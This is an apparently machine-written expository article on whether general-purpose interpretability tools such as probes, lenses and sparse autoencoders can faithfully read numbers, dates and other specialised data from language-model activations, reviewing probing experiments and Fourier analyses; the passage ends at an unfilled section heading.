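# Can general-purpose interpretability tools explain numbers and other specialised data?

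## What interpretability tools read, and why the type of data matters

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they turn inputs into outputs. Developers choose how to train a network but not what it learns, so researchers have built tools that translate its internal numbers into something a person can read, such as a label or a word. Most of the tools for language models were developed on ordinary words, but researchers now also apply them to integers, dates, image patches and DNA bases. Each of these is a data type, a kind of content with its own structure. A general-purpose tool has the same form for every data type, while a specialised tool builds in an assumption about how models encode a particular one.

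### Tokens, activations and the output layer

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually choose the vocabulary so that it compresses text well. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) argue in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* that a vocabulary chosen this way suits numbers badly, because the meaning of a number depends on its digits and their places.

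Model families split numbers into tokens differently. Qwen models and the early Llama models use one token per digit, while Llama 3 has a single token for each integer from 0 to 999. Going from 99 to 100 therefore adds a token in Qwen and none in Llama 3, as the token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) show. *IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator module for Llama 3.1, reports that the model's tokenizer splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45, and 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The token 123 stands for 12,300 in the first case and 1,230,000 in the second, and a model that processes text from left to right cannot tell which until it reaches the later tokens.

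The model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. It learns these embeddings during training, and the embeddings for 153 and 154 start out unrelated. Any similarity between them has to come from the contexts in which the two tokens appear.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer computes two updates for every token and adds them to the running list:

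$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the attention update, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m_\ell$ is the update from a small network that processes each token separately. An activation is the list $h_\ell$ for one token at one layer. Because layers add to this list rather than replace it, one activation can carry the identity of its own token, information from earlier tokens and information that helps predict the next token.

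The output layer multiplies the last activation by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Vision transformers process images in much the same way. They cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token, but the patches don't come from a vocabulary of words.

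### Five families of tool

A probe uses a model's activations, $h$, to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or a number's value. Researchers train it on examples with known answers and test it on examples they held back. The most common kind is linear, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned in training and the function $g$ converts the result into a prediction. A flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one check, which is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The form of the probe also determines what it can find. The assumptions built into a tool are its inductive bias, and some are quite specific. For example, the sinusoidal probe in *Pre-trained Language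 Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) is based on the assumption that models encode numbers as a sum of waves of different periods.

A lens converts an activation from partway through the model into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, and it needs no labels. The logit lens applies the output layer directly to the activation, computing $W_U h_\ell$ and skipping the remaining layers. This works only if the activation is already in the format that the output layer takes as input, and often it is not. The tuned lens first applies a learned correction for each layer, computing $W_U(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$, with the correction trained to make the result match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

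Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take an activation apart. An SAE is a network that rewrites the activation $h$ as a sum $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions from a large learned dictionary and $z$ says how much of each to use. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries, typically by minimising

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

with $\lambda$ setting the price of each additional entry. What comes out is a short list of active entries, or latents, with their strengths. The latents arrive without names. Researchers, or more often another language model, look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and describe what those texts have in common, such as "Arabic text".

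Attribution methods take a whole run of the model, from prompt or picture to answer, and score each word, pixel or internal component by its influence on that answer. Many use gradients, which measure how much the answer would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Barez and colleagues warn that different attribution methods can explain the same prediction quite differently, and that some are insensitive to the parameters of the model they are supposed to explain.

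In an intervention, researchers change an activation and record the effect on the model's output. They may delete a component (ablation), add a direction to try to push behaviour one way (steering), or copy in an activation from a run on another input (patching). They can also use interventions to test directions found with other tools, such as a probe or an SAE.

### Decodable, predicted next, used

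These tools measure different things, and much confusion comes from mistaking one for another. Some measure what information can be decoded from an activation. Others estimate what the model would output next, based on that activation. A third kind tests which information the model uses, by altering that information inside the model and checking whether the output changes.

In the phrase "they have 12 apples", a lens applied to the activation at the token 12 should give high ranks to words that could come next, such as "apples". A probe may recover the value 12 perfectly from the same activation. These results are compatible, so the absence of 12 from the lens's ranking is only weak evidence that the model has lost the number. The probe's success also does not establish that any later layer uses the number.

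*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that a model can use information that probes recover only weakly, and that probes can recover information from activations that no longer affect the model's answer. Huang and Chang trained a small vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, which it learned to do without error. They then ran it on pairs of images, for example one with shapes A and B and one with A alone, and copied A's activation from the first run into the second, a method called patching. Although shape A is identical in both images, patching in the middle layers changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. Linear probes recovered the count only weakly from such tokens at that depth. In the last layers, probes recovered the count from the object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer.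 The effect held across 20 image pairs, though in images with more shapes patching often restored only part of the count. An experiment on one small model and one artificial task cannot show how common such mismatches are in language models, but it does show that a probe's accuracy does not measure whether the model uses the information.

An explanation is faithful when it correctly reports what the model represents or computes, and what that requires depends on the question. A claim that a number is decodable is faithful if the activation really carries the number, and the probe has neither computed it from other clues nor picked up something that merely tends to accompany it. A poor score is harder to interpret than a good one because it may reflect either the activation or the probe. A probe tests decodability only for a restricted class of readers, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026),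 a survey of practical methods, puts it, so the best probe found so far sets a lower bound on how decodable the number is. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a high score shows that information is available, but not how much it shapes the representation.

A claim about the next output is faithful if it agrees with the model's own prediction. Researchers can check a tuned lens directly against the final probabilities. The logit lens is harder to check, because it describes what the model would output if computation stopped early, which it never does. A lens that matches the final answer well may still hide the intermediate steps, and Barez and colleagues report that this problem is worse in the tuned lens than in the logit lens.

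The claim that a model uses a piece of information needs the strictest test. A faithful claim lets us predict how the output will change when someone alters that information, and the alteration should leave unrelated behaviour mostly unchanged. An unchanged output does not disprove the claim, because the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer another way.

### What makes a data type special

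The type of data matters because assumptions that work well for words can fail for numbers and other kinds of data, for several separate reasons.

Integers have an order, and their values are exact. An explanation is still useful if a tool reads "glad" where the model represents "happy", but it is wrong if the tool reads 153 where the model represents 154, and anyone trying to follow a sum through the layers will lose track of it. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) includes among its examples of SAE latents one for two-digit numbers between 10 and 20. That concept is readable, but on its own it does not identify which number the model is adding.

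Days and months run in a cycle, which a single direction may not capture. Many tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a model stores a concept as a direction, and that how far an activation points that way gives the concept's strength. Suppose a model places the seven weekdays evenly around a circle, at angles $2\pi k/7$, with Monday at $k = 0$. Along the direction that points to Monday, a day's position is $\cos(2\pi k/7)$, which is about 0.62 for both Tuesday ($k = 1$) and Sunday ($k = 6$). A tool that reads only this direction cannot tell the two days apart, even though their activations differ. Identifying the day requires reading two directions together. Curved arrangements such as circles and helices are called manifolds.

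The supply of examples also differs between types of data. A researcher studying sentiment can collect as many happy and unhappy sentences as the probe needs, but there are only seven days of the week. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) held one day back for testing, which left six for training. More sentences about Tuesday do not help much, because the probe has to locate a day it was not trained on. With so few distinct values, the result depends mostly on the assumption built into the probe, which is a reason to choose that assumption carefully and also to distrust the result.

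A lens can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary, and there may be no token for the texture of an image patch or the role of a short stretch of DNA. Even then, the lens will return its top-ranked tokens. Barez and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which look reasonable to people, from faithful ones. The difference is especially hard to see with this kind of data because few readers have any intuition about what a particular image patch should mean, whereas most would notice if a tool confused two unrelated everyday topics.

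### The claim and the case against it

Štefánik and colleagues used sinusoidal probes to recover the parts of long numbers that the tuned lens, a general-purpose tool, largely missed. They therefore question "the common practice of designing general-purpose interpretability and explainability tools" and call for methods that fit the type of data. Their evidence covers integers, weekdays, months and number words, but not image patches or proteins. It comes from three model families, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4, all trained mainly on English and none above 30 billion parameters. Their claim could mean that a general-purpose tool needs checking on each data type before anyone trusts it there, or, more strongly, that researchers should largely stop building such tools. A few clear failures are enough to support the milder reading, but the stronger one needs evidence that specialised tools do better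 across many data types, and by enough to justify the work of building them.

A serious argument for general-purpose tools is that a specialised tool can find only what its designer already suspected. Researchers build a sinusoidal probe only when they have reason to look for waves, and they need labels for a property before they can train any probe to detect it. Peng and colleagues defend SAEs on this ground. They accept that SAEs do worse than simple baselines when the researcher names the concept in advance. In one evaluation they cite, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than classifiers that used the raw activations. But they argue that SAEs are useful for finding concepts nobody has named yet, as when someone wants to know which features of a headline predict clicks and has no list to start from.

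In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) present a more general tool. Because existing methods need to be adapted to each problem, they train a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. On models that hint at a secret word but never state it, this oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. Across four auditing tasks, it matched or beat every earlier method that looks inside the model, without further tuning for each task. The tasks concern secret words, a user's gender, hidden instructions and the subject of a model's fine-tuning. None of them requires an exact quantity, so the results don't resolve the complaint about numbers.

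The other argument for common tools is that they make results easier to compare. Barez and colleagues describe a field whose methods already use incompatible measures, which makes progress hard to judge. If every data type had its own probe, a score of 95% on integers and 70% on dates might reflect a difference in the models or only a difference between the probes. Using one tool for every data type avoids differences between probes, but the comparison is still skewed if the tool's assumptions suit integers better than dates.

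The strength of these arguments depends on whether a tool can work without a prior guess about structure. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that SAEs cannot. They show mathematically that each common design favours concepts laid out in a certain way. Two popular designs assume that a flat boundary can separate every concept from the rest, and a third assumes that all concepts take up the same number of dimensions. SAE users don't have to name a concept beforehand, but their choice of design is already a guess about its shape.

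## Probing experiments on numbers: how the form of the probe changes the result

The assumption a probe makes about how a model represents numbers can determine what the probe finds. Between 2019 and 2026, researchers probing language models went from detecting a number's rough size to reading its exact value, and much of that progress came from changes to the probes.

### Ten digits on a circle

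Suppose a model stores the digits 0 to 9 evenly spaced around a circle. Digit $d$ sits at the angle $\theta = 36^\circ \times d$, and its activation is the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The ten points all differ, so the activation is enough to identify the digit.

The simplest probe is a linear regression that predicts the digit's value from the two coordinates. The best fit by least squares is

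$$\hat{d} = 4.5 - \cos\theta - 3.08\,\sin\theta$$

and it explains about 63% of the variance. Its predictions are:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 3.50 | 1.88 | 1.26 | 1.88 | 3.50 | 5.50 | 7.12 | 7.74 | 7.12 | 5.50 |

As in the weekday example, a probe with a single output reads only one direction, here the line from 2 to 7. It therefore gives the same output for 0 and 4, for 1 and 3, for 5 and 9, and for 6 and 8. Rounding the output gives at most two correct digits, 4 and 5. The 4 is correct only if 3.5 rounds up, and the 5 only if 5.5 rounds down.

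A classifier with ten outputs succeeds on the same activations. It has one row of weights for each digit, $w_k = (\cos 36^\circ k, \sin 36^\circ k)$, and the score it gives digit $k$ when the true digit is $d$ is

$$w_k \cdot h = \cos\big(36^\circ (d-k)\big)$$

This equals 1 when $k = d$ and is at most 0.81 for any other digit, so picking the highest score identifies all ten digits correctly. The classifier is as linear as the regression, since every score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. But the regression has to produce a position on a line, whereas the classifier only has to find the best match among ten points.

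The classifier usually misreads values that were absent from training. Suppose researchers leave out 7 and train the classifier to choose among the other nine digits. Training never changes $w_7$ from its random starting value, so the probe will misread 7 except by luck, no matter how many examples of the other digits it is trained on.

Researchers can solve this problem by fixing a rule for the rows in advance. If the rule is that row $k$ is $(\cos 36^\circ k, \sin 36^\circ k)$, the row for 7 follows from the formula. In a real model, they don't know where the circle lies among thousands of coordinates, so the probe has to learn a map from activations to the circle, but it can learn that map from the other nine digits. If the rule is wrong because the model placed the digits around the circle in a scrambled order, a classifier trained on all ten would still identify all ten, but the formula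 would put the row for 7 in the wrong place. Success is therefore evidence for the rule only when the probe is tested on values it wasn't trained on.

### Probes for rough size

The first numeracy probes measured approximate size. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to recover integers from word embeddings, including those from GloVe, which has one fixed vector per word, and BERT, an early transformer. They trained linear regressions and three-layer networks on a random 80% of the integers in a range and tested them on the rest. For the range 0 to 99, the network's typical error (root mean square) was 2.2 with GloVe and 3.2 with BERT. With random vectors it was 29.9, about the same as always guessing the middle of the range. For 0 to 9,999, the errors rose to 174 with GloVe and 432 with BERT. Probes trained on numbers between −500 and 500 also failed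 on larger ones.

The embeddings clearly encoded magnitude, though not precisely enough for arithmetic. Two baselines from the same experiments show how hard such errors are to interpret. In the first, the probe received the number's value instead of an embedding (on a logarithmic scale, which worked best). Its typical error for 0 to 9,999 was 276, higher than with GloVe. The input contained all the information the probe needed, so the error came from the probe or its training. In the second, the embeddings came from a network with random weights that processes numbers character by character. The error for the same range was 44, lower than with any of the pre-trained embeddings. A good score can therefore depend more on how a network receives digits than on anything it has learned.

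Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, moved on to larger language models, two from the Llama 2 family and Mistral 7B. They wrote 9,000 addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits and trained a probe at each layer to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number in the problem:

$$\log_2 \hat{x} = w^T h + b$$

A penalty on large weights kept the fit stable. The predictions correlated strongly with the true logarithms at every layer, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that the models encode the value of numbers linearly. But at every layer, fewer than half of the predicted numbers were within 1% of the true ones. *Language Models Understand Numbers, at Least Partially* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported that fewer than 5% of predictions matched the true number exactly at any layer.

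The strong correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the numbers spanned nine orders of magnitude. If we draw numbers evenly within each length from two to ten digits, length alone explains about 99% of the variance in the logarithm. Length is easy for these models to represent because they use one token per digit. At the first layer, the probe's predictions formed horizontal bands for numbers of the same length. As a control, Zhu and colleagues drew a random number of the same length for each problem and trained a probe to predict it from the same activations. Probes for the real numbers consistently did better, so the activations contain information about the numbers beyond their length.

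They thought the imprecision might arise because the models store numbers imprecisely, or because they store them in a nonlinear form that a linear probe misses. To test for a nonlinear form, they replaced the linear probe with a small neural network of 256 hidden units. It did no better, and they took this as support for a linear or nearly linear encoding. That inference seems too quick. A more flexible probe can express more patterns, but this one still had to output a single logarithm, and it had to learn any digits or cycles from about 7,200 training problems. The task was also very hard, because reading a ten-digit number exactly from its logarithm requires about ten correct decimal places.

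Logarithmic probes remain useful when only rough size matters. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) used them on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with numbers in both ordinary and scientific notation. In Mistral 7B, the median error was 2.3% on template sentences and 19% on scientific papers. Comparing two numbers by their predicted sizes was no more accurate than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. A yes-or-no probe trained to predict which number was larger was 93.5% to 98.9% accurate, depending on the model, though it also did worse on close pairs. Part of its advantage may be that it used the activation at the end of the question, where the model may already have made the comparison.

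### Reading one digit at a time

Models' mistakes suggested a different form. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, noticed that wrong answers often have one wrong digit rather than a slightly wrong value. For a sum with the answer 833, a model is more likely to output 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. They also had it pick the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit. It erred on 6% of pairs when that digit was the units, 3% when it was the tens and 8% when it was the hundreds. If the model compared positions along a line, the pairs that differed only in the units should have been the hardest by far.

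Levy and Geva therefore trained a separate circular probe for each digit. For the digit $x_i$ in position $i$, written in base $b$, the probe is a matrix $P_i$ with two rows, fitted so that

$$P_i h \approx \left(\cos\frac{2\pi x_i}{b},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x_i}{b}\right)$$

The angle of the resulting point gives the digit. The probes were trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200, and a number counted as correct only if every digit was. Excluding the earliest layers, accuracy in base 10 averaged 91% for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. At the best layer, it was 96% for Llama and 100% for Mistral. When all the numbers were placed on a single circle of 2,000 points, average accuracy was about 1% or less.

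Part of this gap comes from how much error each test tolerates. Neighbouring digits on a ten-point circle are 36° apart, so an error of up to 18° still gives the right digit, while neighbours on a 2,000-point circle are only 0.18° apart. Tolerance cannot explain the results for other bases, though. Circles of nine or eleven points tolerate about as much error as circles of ten, but accuracy in those bases was between 7% and 12%. Base 5 was the only other base with high accuracy, at 67% and 72%. That fits a decimal encoding, because the remainder after dividing a number by 5 depends only on its last decimal digit.

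The result is more surprising for Llama than for Mistral, because Mistral uses one token per digit, while Llama uses a single token for 153 that doesn't spell out its digits. In related work, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that plain linear probes recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in eight models of up to 671 billion parameters.

Levy and Geva tested their probe on new numbers, but it had already seen every digit value in training, where each units digit appears about 180 times across 1,800 numbers. Splitting a number into digits turns a problem with 2,000 possible answers into a few problems with ten answers each. However, the researcher has to choose the base, and with a poor choice the same activations would have seemed to contain almost no information about the number.

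### Sinusoidal probes

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík and colleagues wanted to read whole numbers from input embeddings. A model has only one embedding for each number token, so a probe tested on 42 cannot have trained on 42. They chose models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, all of which have a token for every integer from 0 to 999, and compared four probes on an embedding $x$:

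$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = a^T x + b$$

$$f_{\text{log}}(x) = \exp(a^T x + b) - 1$$

$$f_{\text{sin}}(x) = (W_{\text{out}} S)^T (W_{\text{in}} x)$$

$$f_{\text{bin}}(x) = (W_{\text{out}} B)^T (W_{\text{in}} x)$$

The linear and logarithmic probes predict a value, which the researchers round to the nearest integer. The sinusoidal and binary probes are classifiers that give each of the 1,000 numbers a score. Training sets the weights $a$, $b$, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, while $S$ and $B$ are fixed tables. For each number $n$, $S$ lists the values of sine and cosine waves of many frequencies at $n$, and $B$ lists the binary digits of $n$. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ compresses the embedding to a vector of 100 entries, $W_{\text{out}}$ converts the table's values for each number to a vector of the same length, and the score measures how well the two vectors match.

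The tables provide the rule that the ten-way classifier lacked. Even if 154 never appears in training, its code is in the table, and $W_{\text{out}}$ converts that code with weights learned from other numbers. The sinusoidal table needs waves of several periods because they can identify a number together, but no single wave can. A wave of period 10 has the same value at 3, 13 and 23, while a wave of period 1,000 separates distant numbers well but changes very little between 153 and 154. A circle for the units digit is the special case of a sine and a cosine with period 10.

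Kadlčík and colleagues split the 1,000 numbers into 20 groups of 50 and tested the probes on each group in turn after training them on numbers from other groups. The classifiers chose only among the training numbers during training, but among all 1,000 during testing, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The sinusoidal probe was nearly perfect on most models and consistently beat the other three. On Llama 3 1B, it misidentified only 0, 4, 977 and 999, for an accuracy of 99.6%.

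They presented this as contradicting the linear encoding that Zhu and colleagues had reported, but the two studies used different models, and Zhu and colleagues probed much longer numbers at later layers. The comparison of the four probes on the same embeddings is more informative, though not entirely even. The smallest models have embeddings of about 2,000 entries, so an ordinary least-squares regression has more weights than the 950 or fewer numbers it trains on. It can fit those numbers perfectly and still predict other numbers poorly. The binary probe may also be at a disadvantage because ten binary digits cover every number below 1,000, whereas the sinusoidal table has many more waves to combine. The sinusoidal probe works very well in this experiment, but some of its lead may come from these differences in size and fitting.

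A related weakness is that the sinusoidal probe does not strictly require a sinusoidal encoding. $W_{\text{out}}$ can blend the waves freely, and a blend of enough waves can take almost any shape. Štefánik and colleagues therefore built a stricter version, the parametric sinusoidal probe, which drops $W_{\text{out}}$ and gives each compressed feature a single wave. The score of number $n$ for an activation $h$ is

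$$\text{score}_n(h) = \sum_k a_k \sin(\phi_k + f_k n)\,(W_{\text{in}} h)_k$$

Training now sets $W_{\text{in}}$ and each wave's amplitude $a_k$, phase $\phi_k$ and frequency $f_k$. A penalty on the amplitudes shrinks unneeded waves and improved accuracy on unseen numbers.

Štefánik and colleagues fitted this probe and several older ones to every layer of six models, with the numbers in ordinary text, and tested them on numbers absent from training. The two sinusoidal probes were the most accurate. Both exceeded 80% in all but two cases and 90% in most, with the weak results mainly in the first and last layers. The fitted probe relied on a small set of waves in the middle layers but spread its weight over many in the outer layers, where numerical information seems to mix with other information about the text. They also trained probes on all layers but one and tested them on the remaining layer.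 Accuracy was close to 100% on the intermediate layers, so the encoding changes little through the middle of the model. Some of this consistency is expected because each layer only adds to the activation.

### The exception: OLMo 2 32B

The sinusoidal probe does poorly on OLMo 2 32B. Kadlčík and colleagues found little of the wave pattern in the model's number embeddings and described their method as not applicable to it. Yet when they had the model add pairs of numbers below 500, it was wrong only 0.05% of the time. Of the eight models they tested, only Phi 4 did better, with no errors. Llama 3 8B was wrong 0.24% of the time, and the smaller OLMo 2 13B was wrong 0.21% of the time.

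The poor score cannot mean that the numbers are missing, because a model that adds this reliably must be able to tell its inputs apart. Each number has its own token and its own vector in the input embeddings, and a later layer could in principle use those vectors as a lookup table with 1,000 entries and no pattern. A test on unseen numbers instead measures whether the embeddings are regular enough to predict the position of 154 from the positions of other numbers.

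OLMo 2 32B might have no such regularity in its embeddings, or it might have one that waves describe badly. It could also convert the numbers to a regular form in its first few layers. The experiment covered only the input embeddings, so it does not distinguish between these possibilities. It shows that a specialised probe can mislead researchers in the same way as a general one. Someone who had used only the sinusoidal probe on only this model might have concluded that the model represents numbers imprecisely, much as others had concluded from linear probes.

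### Can a strong assumption create what it finds?

One objection to these probes is that the sinusoidal structure they find may be in the probes rather than in the model. A trained probe has many adjustable weights, and the researcher has supplied it with a sinusoidal code for every number.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the random-label check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to address a closely related worry, that a probe memorises the right answers. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels have no linguistic meaning, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called this a control task, and defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

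They applied the test to probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising. ELMo's layers also ranked differently on accuracy and selectivity. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first.

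Control tasks have their own critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its real score, even though other tests in the paper had marked it as the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, since such a probe should be able to learn the labels from any activations. Hewitt and Liang's results also suggest that the activations matter, because their linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on one layer and about 65% on the other. A random label still depends on the word, so any labelling is easier to memorise from a layer that identifies words clearly.

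Testing a probe on numbers that were not in its training data already controls for memorisation. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can beat chance on a control task only for words that appeared in its training data. If every test number is new, any probe's control accuracy will be at chance, and subtracting it from accuracy on the real task changes almost nothing. The remaining worry is that the assumed code might lead the probe to the right answer without help from the embeddings.

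Kadlčík and colleagues tested this by shuffling the embeddings, so that the token 42 might get the vector that belongs to 817. They kept the vectors themselves, the sinusoidal table and the training procedure the same. Accuracy on unseen numbers fell to zero, as it did when they replaced the embeddings with random vectors. The assumption alone therefore can't produce correct readings.

The shuffle is strong evidence that the embeddings contain a regular order, but weaker evidence of what kind, because shuffling would destroy a spiral, a grid or any other smooth arrangement just as thoroughly as a set of waves. The evidence for waves in particular comes from the comparison with other probes, the success of the stricter parametric version, and the periodic patterns that researchers see when they analyse the embeddings without a probe.

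More selective shuffles could separate these possibilities. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model answer correctly. The probes could do fairly well just by detecting how far into the reasoning the state occurs, so one control shuffles the true labels only among states at the same position. This leaves that shortcut intact and removes any other link between the states and their labels. For numbers, one could shuffle labels only among those with the same last digit and see how much of the accuracy remains. The same-length random numbers that Zhu and colleagues used followed this logic.

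Researchers can also check a probe by testing it on a new kind of input. Levy and Geva trained their circular probes on numerals and then applied them, unchanged, to the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy reached 68.6% at the best layer. Since the probes were not trained on number words, the model must represent "twenty-two" and "22" in partly the same way.

Another test is whether the model makes more arithmetic errors on numbers that the probe misreads. For Llama 3 1B, 4 is the only misread number that could appear in the addition problems. About 0.4% of those problems contain a 4, but 4.6% of the model's addition errors involve one. Subtraction has no such excess, since about 0.6% of the problems contain a misread number, compared with 0.4% of the errors. With so few misread numbers, this is only weak evidence of a link, and *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate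 Representations of Numbers* follows it up by altering the embeddings themselves.

### Information depends on the reader

These experiments measure different quantities, which is why they seem to disagree about how much numerical information a model holds. In standard information theory, the information an activation carries about a number does not depend on how hard it is to extract. By that measure, the ten-digit circle contains all the information about which number is represented, and so do 1,000 distinct embeddings in any arrangement. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with coded messages intercepted from an enemy. Under the standard theory, the messages contain the enemy's plans even if the person who intercepted them cannot decrypt them.

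Xu and colleagues define information relative to a family of readers, $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear regressions or all small neural networks. They first measure how uncertain the best reader in the family remains about $Y$ (the number) after seeing $X$ (the activation):

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability, or probability density, that reader $f$ gives to the true answer, and the infimum picks out the best reader. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best reader in the same family that sees no activation:

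$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If the family contains every possible reader, usable information equals the standard measure of information. If it contains only linear regressions with a fixed spread of errors, Xu and colleagues show that usable information equals the share of variance explained multiplied by the variance of $Y$. For the ten digits, that is 0.63 × 8.25, or about 5.2 out of a maximum of 8.25. For ten-way linear classifiers, the same circle provides all $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits needed to identify a digit. The two amounts are in different units and can't be compared directly, but usable information is 63% of its maximum for the regression and 100% for the classifier.

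*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about activations in general: a strongly nonlinear encoding can hold a great deal of information even if a given family of probes can use very little of it. Zhu and colleagues found that regressions on the logarithm could recover numbers only roughly, while Kadlčík and colleagues found that sinusoidal classifiers could recover them almost fully. Both findings can be right, because they depend on the probe. Any claim about how precisely the model represents numbers therefore needs to specify the probe used.

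The framework also helps with the objection about strong assumptions. Xu and colleagues prove that if $X$ and $Y$ are independent, usable information is zero for every family, so no assumption can extract a number from an activation unrelated to it. With limited data, a probe can still appear to succeed by accident. Their bound on that error shrinks with more examples and grows with the flexibility of the family. A narrow family such as the parametric sinusoidal probe therefore has less room for accidental success than a large neural network, but it is more likely to miss structure that doesn't fit, as with OLMo 2 32B. A strong assumption makes a high score more trustworthy and a low score less so, provided that the researchers fixed the assumption before seeing the test results. If they try many codes and report only the best, they have in effect used a much larger family.

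A high score can also mislead when the probe computes something that the model has not. Suppose an activation stores two numbers, $a$ and $b$, along separate directions. A linear probe can output $a + b$ by adding the two readings, even if the model never computes the sum. The high score then shows only that a linear reader can get the sum from the activation.

Computation inside the model can also make information easier to use. In standard information theory, processing data never adds information about the original message, but it can increase the amount a reader is able to use, as decryption does. The early layers of a language model might do this for numbers by turning irregular embeddings into a form that a simple probe or a later layer can read. This is a plausible account of OLMo 2 32B, and probing its later layers would test it. Štefánik and colleagues probed later layers only in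 smaller models, so their results do not show whether OLMo 2 32B develops a sinusoidal code after its input embeddings.

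## Studies in which different measurements of numbers disagree

Evidence that models encode numbers as waves comes from probes and from Fourier spectra of the embeddings, which researchers can compute without labels or training. A Fourier spectrum suits numbers because it is designed to find repeating patterns, but it can suggest that a model has learned about digits when a probe finds no sign of this.

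### Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10

Take one coordinate of the number embeddings and list its values for the tokens 0, 1, 2 and so on. The list is a series, much like a record of daily temperatures, and a Fourier transform splits it into waves. For $N$ number tokens with embeddings $e(n)$, the component at frequency $\nu$ (a wave of period $1/\nu$) is

$$F_\nu = N^{-1/2} \sum_{n<N} \big(\cos 2\pi\nu n - i \sin 2\pi\nu n\big)\, e(n)$$

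The power $\lVert F_\nu \rVert^2$ is the total strength of that wave over all coordinates. A spike at period 10 means that the power there is clearly higher than at neighbouring frequencies, as it would be if the last digit of a number affected its embedding.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2 XL, and similar spikes in other pre-trained models. Any pattern that repeats every ten numbers is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, so the spike at 2.5 needs no separate explanation.

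Besides the spikes, other experiments support their claim that models add with these waves. After they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add numbers up to 260, it was 99.7% accurate. When they filtered the waves with periods of about 10 or less out of every layer's updates, accuracy fell to 27%. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% when they trained it on addition from scratch, but 100% when they gave it fixed pre-trained embeddings and started everything else from random values.

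### A model with spikes but no readable digits

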